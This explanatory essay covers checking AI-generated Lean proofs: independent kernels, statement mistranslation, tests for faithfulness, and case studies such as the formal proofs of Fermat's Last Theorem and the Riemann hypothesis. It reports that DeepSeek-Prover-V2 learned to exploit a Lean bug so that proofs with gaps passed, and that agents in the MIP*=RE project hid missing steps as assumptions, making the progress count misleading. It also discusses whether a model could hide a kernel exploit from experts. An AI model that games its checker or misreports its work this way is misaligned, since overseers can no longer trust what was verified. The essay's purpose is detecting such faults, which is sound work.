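Since version 4.35.0, in October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron), and one command rechecks a project with all of them. A month later, people used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The five kernels, counting the official one, are not all independent, because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely and con-ron deliberately follows con-leche. Con-ron's copying is much less of a problem, because the part it shares with con-leche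 has a consistency proof. Carneiro and others are working on a similar proof for lean4lean. In August, that proof didn't yet cover the kind of definition behind the Collatz bug, and de Moura says that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

Large libraries are a problem for all of these kernels. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines, about twenty times the size of mathlib, and says the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale that far. The kernels need more compact export files and a way to check only what has changed. A loop that adds theorems every round especially needs a way to check only the changes, since otherwise it has to recheck its whole library each time or put off checking.

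### Whether provers exploit the checker unasked

Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. Breitner works on Lean's checkers, so his report is reassuring about deliberate attacks on the kernel. But a prover can also learn during training to rely on a bug that brings rewards, without planning an attack.

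That seems to have happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Ren and colleagues gave the model a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 for any other, and they ran their experiments with Lean 4.9.0. The front end of that version had a bug that, in certain circumstances, made Lean report success for a proof with a gap, without a warning and without the kernel properly checking the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three of the model's published solutions that depended on this bug. Rute wrote at the time that the model had learned to exploit it, and that DeepSeek had apparently checked proofs only by running them through Lean. A better kernel would not have helped, because the bug was in the front end.

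Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much this habit can distort results. They gave the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model 659 university competition problems. It either wrote whole proofs directly or followed a search method that broke each problem into parts. They first counted every proof that compiled and didn't contain the word "sorry". Then they listed the axioms behind each proof and removed those that depended on sorryAx:

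| Method and attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Removed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 32 attempts | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs, 128 attempts | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Search, 32 attempts | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Search, 128 attempts | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were invalid. For whole proofs, making four times as many attempts added one real solution and four false ones. These results come from single runs with small counts, but the pattern fits the earlier calculation about retries. Vamshi and Yang's search method may just have given the model more chances to use the trick it already had. They don't think the method produced a new one.

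They ran the same check on two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover, and found no invalid proofs of this kind, so training with Lean doesn't inevitably produce this behavior. But it can pass from one system to another, and Bailey and colleagues started their prover, conjecturer and Guide from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Any loop built on that model should list the axioms behind every proof before giving a reward, because rewarding even a few invalid proofs that go undetected could reinforce the behavior.

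It is harder to say whether a model could find a new bug in the kernel and hide it from experts. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its writers, Max and Thomas, on a version of this question. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that nobody discovers for at least 48 hours, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine the proof. The flaw can be either a bug or a subtly wrong statement. Max points out that reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat. Thomas, who works on Lean software, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks it would be hard to make a bad proof look normal under every tool that experts can use to inspect it. Kumar's bad definition, for example, produced an error as soon as someone wrote it out as ordinary Lean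 code. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit buried in a very large proof, since a model can easily write 100 million lines.

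## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a perfect kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives an example that takes two lines of Lean:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n > 2 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as well-formed. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound kernel would therefore reject any attempted proof. A system that also attempts disproofs, as AlphaProof did in training, would disprove the statement immediately and could then record Fermat's Last Theorem as false.

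An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, contained a mistranslation that made a hard problem trivial. The problem is about an endless word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N is at least 3. The Lean version expressed "minimal" by assuming that no number smaller than N is a period. But 0 counts as a period of every word in Lean, since shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged. No word can satisfy the assumption, so the statement can be proved without solving the problem.

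Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that exploits a mistake in the formal statement, which excludes all smaller periods, including 0, instead of only those greater than 0. The proof shows that 0 both is and isn't a period, then derives the conclusion from that contradiction. The kernel was right to accept the proof, because the theorem is vacuously true. Proving a correct version would have required the model to solve the actual problem.

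### Common faults

| Fault | Example | What happens to the formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong domain | Fermat's Last Theorem for numbers that include 0 | It becomes false |
| Wrong quantifier | "One δ works for every ε" instead of "every ε has its own δ", in the definition of continuity at a point | It covers only functions that are constant near the point |
| Extra assumption | An unproved premise becomes a condition of the theorem | It becomes weaker |
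| Weakened conclusion | "For some prime p" becomes "for some number p" | It becomes trivial |
| Default value | A subtraction gives 0 where the answer should be negative | It becomes false |
| Wrong definition | Signed area replaces ordinary area | It describes a different problem |

The weakened conclusion in the table comes from an exercise to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (a type of subgroup defined in terms of p) for some prime p. The Lean version left out the word "prime", so it can be proved by taking p = 1 and the subgroup that contains only the identity.

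Default values arise because a function in Lean must return a value for every input. Mathlib therefore sets a/0 and the square root of a negative number to 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. One problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite asks on which day t, from 1 to 6, the quantity t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is t = 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But with natural-number subtraction, 4 − 24 is 0 and the total is 180, so the formal statement of the correct answer is false.

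Erdős problem 507 concerns the smallest triangle formed by a set of points. *h1* (2026), which describes a Lean prover, reports that the formal version used signed area, which can be negative, and let the corners of a triangle coincide. Proofs of that version don't establish the geometric result.

An extra assumption can also conceal a gap in a proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that depended on a premise nobody had yet proved in Lean. The developers first left it as "sorry", which an automatic tracker flagged, and then made it an explicit assumption of the theorem. This is legitimate if everyone knows about it, but an assumption isn't an axiom, so someone who checks only the list of axioms would miss the gap and think the theorem was complete.

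Such faults are common when AI systems translate mathematics into formal statements. A GPT-5.2 agent with tools translated 227 graduate-level statements from *Beyond Compilation* (2026) into Lean. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% were faithful, so about a third of those that compiled did not mean the same as the original.

### What a proof filters out

No proof of a false statement will pass, so a mistranslation that is false can't get into a library as a theorem. But a mistranslation that is too weak gets in more easily than a faithful statement, because it is easier to prove. Suppose a loop writes 100 statements, of which 60 are faithful, 20 are false because of a mistranslation, and 20 are too weak. If its prover proves 20 of the faithful statements, none of the false ones and 16 of the weak ones, then 16 of the 36 stored theorems, or 44%, are weaker than intended, compared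 with 20% of the statements it wrote.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that faulty statements can either lower or raise benchmark scores. They corrected by hand 20 problems whose defects could be proved. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. On another benchmark, ProofNet, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that its statements are right.

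A surprisingly easy proof can be a warning that the formal statement doesn't say what was meant. The AI system Aristotle proved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the fault until the trivial proof appeared. People expect a famous problem to need a long proof, so a short one makes them suspicious. There is no such expectation for a conjecture that an AI system has just generated in a closed loop.

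### Searching for counterexamples and disproofs

The most direct test is to put values into the statement and see whether it fails. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a checker that tries small cases, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10 and short lists. Small cases are well suited to finding mistranslations, which often fail at 0 or for an empty set. However, this range would miss n = 40, which is a counterexample to the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

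They ran this checker and others on 13 overlapping versions of five benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in all. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate of a defect. Half of the 398 concerned axioms that one benchmark had declared in its own problem files, and 79 were counterexamples. Most of the other warnings were about risky patterns that may be harmless in context, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't 0.

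*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a numerical check for formulas with real or complex numbers. A program picks sample points and computes both sides of the formula with mpmath, a separate mathematics package. The check is fairly independent because a language model's misreading of the statement won't affect mpmath's arithmetic. Among statements from *Beyond Compilation*, it flagged 41 that the benchmark had labelled correct, and experts who reviewed them found a real defect in every one.

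Many of these defects were already in the English source. One exercise claims that for any suitable function f there is a single constant C such that a certain error is at most C|z|ᵐ⁺¹ for every m. With f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the error is |z|, so the claim requires |z| ≤ C|z|², which no fixed C satisfies as z approaches 0. The Lean translation was faithful to the false claim, and all the language-model judges that Mei and Douglas tested accepted it.

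The numerical check can't evaluate limits or infinite sums, and it can miss isolated points where a formula fails. It also can't detect when the Lean statement covers fewer cases than the source, because a true formula restricted to half of its domain is still true and passes at every sample point.

Trying to prove a formal statement's negation can catch errors even when nobody can test the statement by plugging in values. If a prover succeeds, the kernel certifies that the formal statement is false. But the result doesn't show whether the conjecture was false or the translation was wrong. An earlier Lean version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture left out the condition that the space be Hausdorff, meaning that any two points lie in non-overlapping regions. As *h1* notes, the statement then covered spaces that the conjecture was never about, and someone found a counterexample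 among them, which refuted the formal statement but didn't settle the conjecture.

A false statement looks like a hard one if nobody tries to prove its negation. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to formalize about 30,000 lines of statistical learning theory under human supervision. They found three false statements that had survived several rounds of review by the AI. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which isn't valid if the curve rises above the rectangle. Another was a claim that at least one of several alternatives must hold, although for some parameter values none does. The third required a limit on how fast a certain count grows, which its assumptions didn't guarantee.

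The agents couldn't prove the three statements and kept reporting "sorry". They proposed increasingly drastic changes to the structure of the proofs rather than questioning the statements. A person found the mistakes by constructing counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people review each statement before anyone tries to prove it, and that repeated failure prompt another look at the statement. They call successful proofs of wrong statements the most dangerous kind of failure, but these three statements were false, so the kernel accepted no proof of them.

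Reviewing agents have since had more success. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude agents in the August 2026 run usually checked whether another agent's statement was true before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones this way. Anthropic doesn't say how many they missed. The agents could also compare their statements with established mathematics, which they couldn't do with a new conjecture.

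### Testing for contradictory assumptions

If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the theorem is vacuously true and no search will find a counterexample. The assumptions have to be tested separately. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing the conclusion with False and running nine automatic provers on the new statement. If any of them proves it, the assumptions are contradictory. The test doesn't need an existing proof of the theorem, but it misses contradictions that are too hard for those provers to find.

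Mei and Douglas take a proof that the prover has already found, replace its goal with an arbitrary, unrelated statement, and run the proof again. A legitimate proof should now fail, because it was written for a different goal. If the proof still compiles, it doesn't depend on the goal, most likely because it derives a contradiction from the assumptions. The CombiBench proof would still compile, and so fail this test, because it discards the goal once it has derived a contradiction.

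This test caught an error in a theorem that had passed every other check. The proof compiled, and every language-model judge accepted the translation. The source, a reference work on special functions, lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral (a function from optics) in order of increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increase. The same region contains zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no list of all the zeros can begin with the smallest real part.

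In a closed loop, every theorem in the library has a proof, so the loop can run this test on all of them. But the test may miss a vacuous theorem if its proof rearranges the conclusion before reaching the contradiction, because the proof will then fail on the new goal for an unrelated reason.

Mei and Douglas also look for theorems that have a standard one-step proof, since a definition may have made the claim true automatically. This produces many false alarms because some worthwhile facts are easy to prove. On *Beyond Compilation*, where the statements had no finished proofs to rerun, 10 of the 23 warnings from the vacuity check were mistaken.

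### Dropping one assumption at a time

Che and colleagues also remove each assumption in turn and check whether the theorem still holds. For example, the theorem that n − m + m = n for natural numbers assumes that m is at most n. This assumption is necessary because when n = 0 and m = 1, 0 − 1 is defined as 0, so n − m + m is 1 instead of 0. If the original proof still works without an assumption, the assumption was redundant, and the reviewer can ask why it was there.

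A redundant assumption is often harmless. An assumption does more damage when the proof needs it but the source doesn't include it. A test that removes assumptions to find redundant ones would probably miss the unproved premise in the MIP* = RE project, because the proof should fail without it. The test would miss a contradictory assumption for the same reason, since a proof by contradiction depends on it.

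Che and colleagues ran all three tests on 1,527 statements that people had already labelled faithful or unfaithful. Most were textbook exercises translated by models. If only a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions counts as a fault, the tests flagged 47 statements, 45 of which were labelled unfaithful. The other two are translations of an exercise about natural numbers. They were labelled faithful but are false at n = 0, so the labels may well be wrong. If a redundant assumption also counts, the tests flagged 85 statements, 75 of which were labelled unfaithful.

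But the tests found only 5% of the unfaithful statements with the strict rule and 8% with the broader one. The figures imply that about 60% of all the statements were unfaithful, as were about 59% of those that passed the strict tests, so passing was almost no evidence that a statement was faithful. Most of the unfaithful statements the tests missed were true and had consistent assumptions, but were about the wrong thing. Finding those requires knowing what the statement was supposed to mean.

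### Translating back into prose

A language model can compare the Lean statement with the source. In Mei and Douglas's version, one model reads the Lean statement and its definitions, with all comments removed, and translates them into English. A second model compares this translation with the source. If the comments were left in, the first model might repeat one that describes what the author meant to write.

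*AIProver* (2026) describes a similar check in which a model rereads its own translation. The model has to match each clause in the English to part of the Lean. It then looks for anything in the Lean that has no counterpart in the English, which could reveal an extra assumption. The model's instructions also list faults that the compiler misses, such as using a constant with a similar name or fixing a value that should vary.

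These comparisons can find faults that the automatic tests can't, but they are less reliable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried several 2025 models on 92 problems with known labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the faults, but only 30% of its objections were right. In Che and colleagues' experiment, a newer open model flagged 78 graduate-level statements, 40 of them correctly.

Mei and Douglas combined a direct comparison, back-translation and their automatic checks, and rejected a statement if any of them found a fault. They compared this with asking GPT-5.5 once:

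| Statements | Accepted statements that were wrong: GPT-5.5 | Accepted statements that were wrong: all checks | Correct statements rejected: GPT-5.5 | Correct statements rejected: all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combination accepts fewer wrong statements but rejects many more that the datasets label correct. Some of those labels were wrong, since experts found real defects in 61 of the rejected statements that *Beyond Compilation* labels correct. The result for special functions is the least convincing, because Mei and Douglas built that dataset themselves and modelled some of its errors on earlier mistakes in their project. Even so, for a loop that stores what it accepts, rejecting some good statements is usually better than accepting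 wrong ones.

Back-translation can't reveal a mistake in the source, as the false exercise shows. It can also miss a fault that both models overlook. In the Fresnel case, the models accepted the translation even though the difference between "absolute value" and "real part" was visible in the text.

### How much an expert has to read

Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would notice the problem with 0 in the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader who checks the final statement can skip most of the code. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) makes this point about the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A critic had objected that the proof relies on a trivially true condition, but the final theorem has no assumptions, so a useless intermediate step can't weaken it. The result depends on whether the final statement is the Riemann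 hypothesis and whether the kernel checked the proof properly.

In Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, agents wrote the statements of 29,511 theorems, and people wrote only the one-line goal. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a comparison tool confirmed that the goal matches mathlib's statement of the theorem. A reader can therefore trust the final theorem without reading the other statements, but anyone who wants to reuse one of those theorems elsewhere has to read its statement. In a closed loop, later rounds may cite any theorem in the library, so every statement has to be checked.

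A short statement may also depend on long definitions. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) likens checking a theorem that uses newly written definitions to reading it together with a dictionary. Many people have examined mathlib's definitions, but perhaps nobody has examined the new ones. The preferred problems on Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization therefore mostly use mathlib's existing definitions, with perhaps a page of extra setup.

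Some important theorems take far more than a page to state formally. Xena cites a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib. All of that code is needed just to state the conjecture.

Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups has a similar problem. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These definitions cover all 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional groups that don't belong to any of the regular families, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet define. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He wrote that the strongest evidence that the theorem was stated correctly was that Axiom's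 system had proved it.

A proof that passes is evidence against some errors in the definitions. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no proof of it could pass. But a proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too loose. If one entry on the list accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial. People should therefore check most carefully for definitions that let in too much.

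### Lean code that proves something else

Readers can also wrongly assume that the Lean code proves a paper's main result. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, but for about 38 (13%) the code doesn't state the main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers this result impressive, but it is not the full conjecture.

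OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so the system didn't cheat, but someone could read "comes with Lean code" as "Lean has checked the main result". The same care applies to OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI makes broader claims in the six accompanying papers, including that infinitely many such spaces exist.

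Even if the formal theorem is the right one, its proof may differ from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a difference in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. A model that has to produce a Lean proof can change the argument wherever the written version doesn't work. The finished Lean proof then shows that the formal theorem holds, but not that the written proof is correct.

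Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't mean that a particular theorem is hard to translate. The difference between the two Navier–Stokes proofs doesn't cast doubt on the formal theorem, but it would matter to a loop that trained on the written proofs, since the kernel would never have checked them.

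### When the system also wrote the conjecture

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems in Lean, sorts misformalizations by origin: a clear source was translated wrongly, the source left out details, or the source misstated what its author meant. In each case, someone had a statement in mind before it was written in Lean. For an Erdős problem, people can consult the original paper, related results and specialists. Several attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 led people to refine the informal problem.

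In a closed loop, one model may write the informal conjecture, the definitions and the Lean statement. In the earlier example, the informal conjecture is that n² + n + 41 is always prime, but the library defines "prime" as "odd and greater than 1". Nothing outside the loop determines whether to correct the conjecture or the definition. The easiest repair is to change the conjecture to match the theorem, after which back-translation will show no mismatch.

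Another option is to drop the prose and treat the Lean statement as the conjecture, which leaves no translation to get wrong. Kasaura and colleagues came close to this when they named their definitions P1, P2 and P3. A theorem can still be vacuous, however. The risk of misinterpretation also returns as soon as a person, or a model in a later round, assumes that a definition with a name such as "prime" has its usual meaning.

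In this situation, only tests that use the Lean code alone still work. They look for counterexamples, try to prove the negation, replace the goal or drop assumptions. These are mostly the tests that found so few of the unfaithful statements in Che and colleagues' experiment. Finding the rest requires a separate record of what the statement was supposed to mean. For example, *Sage* (2026) reports a test that compares a model's translation of an Olympiad problem with a version written by people. For 70 of 91 problems, the kernel verified proofs that each version implies the other. Even this test needed a language model to check that the proofs really connected the two versions, because any two true statements imply each other. The test also can't be used on a new conjecture, which has no human version to compare with.

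If a loop uses mathlib's definition of a prime number, the meaning comes from people outside the loop, and the model can't change it to suit a theorem. For a new definition, people can supply examples to check it against before the loop proves anything. Defining a prime as "odd and greater than 1" would fail this check, since it excludes 2 and includes 9.

Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, show how much a little outside information can help. Their system learns the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, writes the rules in Lean, and proves how many actions a win must take. In all six runs on levels that allowed too few actions to win, its proofs were valid. But in two of those runs it had the rules wrong, and the minimum it proved was too high for the real game. When told only that a win with fewer actions existed, it revised its rules and proved the right minimum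 both times. A newly invented mathematical definition has no real game to check it against, so this kind of correction is possible only if the definition also covers examples that people already understand.

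## What formal checking has caught and missed in practice

People have now formalized enough well-known proofs to compare the effort involved with the problems it uncovered. In most cases they found small gaps or mistakes in the written proof, or none, and the theorem still held. Researchers have also tested formally verified software, which shows more directly what formal proofs miss.

### Four proofs that people formalized by hand

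Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem combined a long argument written by people with computer calculations. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40% of one written section by hand and in 1981 reported a significant error, which Appel and Haken later corrected. Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, started work on a formal proof in Coq with Benjamin Werner and completed it in 2005. He followed a simpler proof from 1997, which requires checking only 633 arrangements of countries. Mathematicians previously had to trust the programs that checked the arrangements, but Gonthier proved in Coq that the calculations establish what the argument needs. He reported no serious error in the 1997 proof.

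Gonthier then led a team of about fifteen people who formalized the odd order theorem between 2006 and 2012, which states that any finite group with an odd number of elements breaks down completely into groups of prime size. Walter Feit and John Thompson's 1963 proof fills 255 pages, and the classification of finite simple groups depends on it. The team worked from two later books that reorganize the argument, and first had to build much of the necessary algebra in Coq. The formalization left this theorem unchanged too.

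The Kepler conjecture was a harder test of formal checking because referees had been unable to finish checking its proof by hand. According to the conjecture, no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. A panel of twelve referees reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations.

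Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof in the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. One part checked a list of 5,128 graphs meant to cover every possible counterexample. If any were missing, a denser packing could have gone unnoticed. Nipkow, Bauer and Schultz proved in Isabelle that the list was complete and that 2,771 of the graphs were enough. In 2010, Hales and colleagues published a revised version of the proof with a list of errata. Flyspeck finished in 2014 and confirmed the conjecture as stated.

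According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself, whereas Hales had wanted to convince the world. In December 2020, Scholze asked for help formalizing a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He still had some doubts and suspected that nobody else had worked through the details. In the resulting project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a team led by Johan Commelin formalized the hardest part in Lean in about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022.

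In *Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2021), Scholze described a problem that had worried him. The written argument had overlooked that an infimum, the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers, need not belong to the set. For example, the infimum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is 0, which is not in the set. Minor changes fixed the problem. Scholze thought an informal check would probably have missed it, and said it was exactly the kind of oversight that had made him ask for a formal proof.

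### A gap in a published proof

Sébastien Gouëzel found a more serious gap while formalizing the geometry of hyperbolic spaces in Isabelle. Triangles in these spaces are thin, meaning each side stays within some distance δ of the other two. By the Morse lemma, a path that is roughly as short as possible stays close to a shortest path between the same two points.

Vladimir Shchur had published a bound on that distance in 2013. It is proportional to λ²(C + δ), where λ and C measure how inefficient the path can be. Gouëzel found a gap in the proof. He and Shchur repaired it in *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma* (2019), and Gouëzel checked in Isabelle that the distance is at most 92λ²(C + δ).

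The bound kept its form, so nobody testing it on examples would have found a counterexample. As with Dehn's lemma, the theorem was true but the published proof didn't establish it. This case is also more informative about ordinary papers than the famous cases are, because the result was fairly specialized and no panel of referees had announced doubts.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

People found the serious error in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem long before anyone formalized it. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, writes that Andrew Wiles's first version, from 1993, contained a mistake that he repaired with Richard Taylor. The correct proof appeared in 1995.

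Anthropic's agents started formalizing the theorem on 7 August 2026 and finished eleven days later, after producing about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard writes that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib, even on the 96-core machine Anthropic lent him. He also checked the proof with Comparator, which accepted it.

The main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier formal proof covers the odd regular primes, which include 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, so together they cover every odd prime.

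Buzzard had been 99.9% sure that the original proof was right, and wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the formalization. As far as he could tell, it faithfully follows the early literature. It does show that AI agents can formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics in days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of the theorem. That run adds little to what people know about errors in mathematics, because experts had already studied the original proof for thirty years.

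### Corrections to a proof behind MIP\* = RE

The most detailed list of corrections came from formalizing a much newer proof, that of MIP\* = RE. This theorem is about a questioner and two powerful but untrusted provers who share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. Roughly, the theorem is that if a computer program eventually stops, the provers can convince the questioner that it does.

The original proof of MIP\* = RE relied on a test with a gap in its analysis, which also affected three related results. The researchers replaced it with a weaker test that checks whether the provers' answers fit a single polynomial of limited degree. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* describes how AI agents, under human supervision, took 63 days to formalize the proof that the replacement works.

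The project recorded 25 places where the paper and the formalization initially disagreed. Some were faults in the Lean version, but others were mistakes in the paper:

- The theorem required a parameter k to be at least md, where m is the number of variables in the polynomial and d is the limit on its degree in each variable. A later step needs k to be at least 400md. The paper's weaker condition was a typographical error.
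- If d = 0, the printed condition allowed k = 0, which the proof can't handle. The formal theorem requires k to be positive.
- One error bound contained the coefficient 40 where it should have had 42, because the written proof had left out a term.

The paper's final bound still holds under the two stricter conditions on k. The researchers later proved a better bound by avoiding two square roots in the last stage of the argument.

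The agents' progress was harder to judge than these corrections suggest. On 29 April 2026, only one "sorry" placeholder remained, but 114 of the 283 target definitions and theorems still weren't fully formalized. Agents had moved some of the missing steps into assumptions. When later audits restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose to ten before reaching zero on 23 May. Anyone judging progress by this count would have wrongly thought that the project was almost finished, and later that it was going backwards.

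People made the final judgement about whether the formal version of the main theorem meant the same as the published one. One of the researchers behind the original paper compared the two, and he and the team examined the definitions the formal version relies on. Thomas Vidick has since used the library to complete a formal proof of MIP\* = RE itself.

### How outsiders checked the Riemann hypothesis

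On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was a four-page note but no paper, and that the proof existed only as Lean code. The code was 17 million lines long, so nobody could check it by reading it through.

The Lean and mathlib communities announced the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

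1. The statement is mathlib's own, and experts had already examined it. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also leaves out s = 1, where the function is infinite and Lean supplies a default value. That value isn't 0, so the exception makes no difference.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
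3. Two separate tools confirmed that the proved theorem matches mathlib's statement.
4. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log on the first evening. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the verified checker con-leche took just over three minutes on 64.

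Some checks ended without a verdict. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean didn't support one definition in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported the definition and accepted the proof. Lean4lean reached its time limit on five files and passed them after Sutherland raised the limit. When he last updated the log that evening, Comparator and the official kernel's check of the export were still running. An automated loop needs to treat "no verdict" as a separate outcome, because counting it as a pass would let in unchecked theorems, and counting it as a failure would have thrown out a correct proof in this case.

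Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. But Claude didn't write nanoda, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a closed loop's output, because the proof is huge and no person has read it. But a closed loop poses its own conjectures, whereas the Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and people wrote the mathlib definitions it relies on before the proof existed.

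### A thousand warnings in Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released a far larger collection of mathematics that AI systems, including Gemini 4, had translated from research papers into Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites an outside count of 27,939 papers, most of them recent work in mathematics and computer science.

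According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), 1,109 papers have records that list a "refuted key result". That is about 4% of the collection, but it doesn't follow that 4% of the papers contain a false result. These are warnings from an AI system, and according to the project's records, agents had reviewed the translations and nobody had contacted the papers' authors.

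The count could be too high because a counterexample may refute only a mistranslation, or a statement that omits a convention the author took for granted. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. Some proofs also depend on "megatheorems", known results that the project added as axioms because no formal proof was available. If a megatheorem is formalized incorrectly, any proof that uses it is in doubt.

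One record concerns a paper on Bayesian learning that assumed a loss function reaches its minimum. The AI system gave a counterexample in which the loss gets ever closer to 0 without reaching it, and Lean confirmed the counterexample. Several theorems in the paper relied on the assumption, but adding the missing condition repaired them. Scholze had worried about this kind of slip. Another record lists four possible discrepancies in a quantum computing paper, none of which affects the algorithm or how fast it runs.

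The count could also be too low, because it covers refuted results rather than faulty proofs. Noam Zeilberger, a computer scientist, found that the release included one of his papers from 2018. Formalizing it had revealed an unsound step in the proof of a lemma, along with an easy fix. The lemma was true, so there was nothing to refute. Zeilberger agreed that the step was wrong and suspected that the referees had read it too quickly because they believed the lemma.

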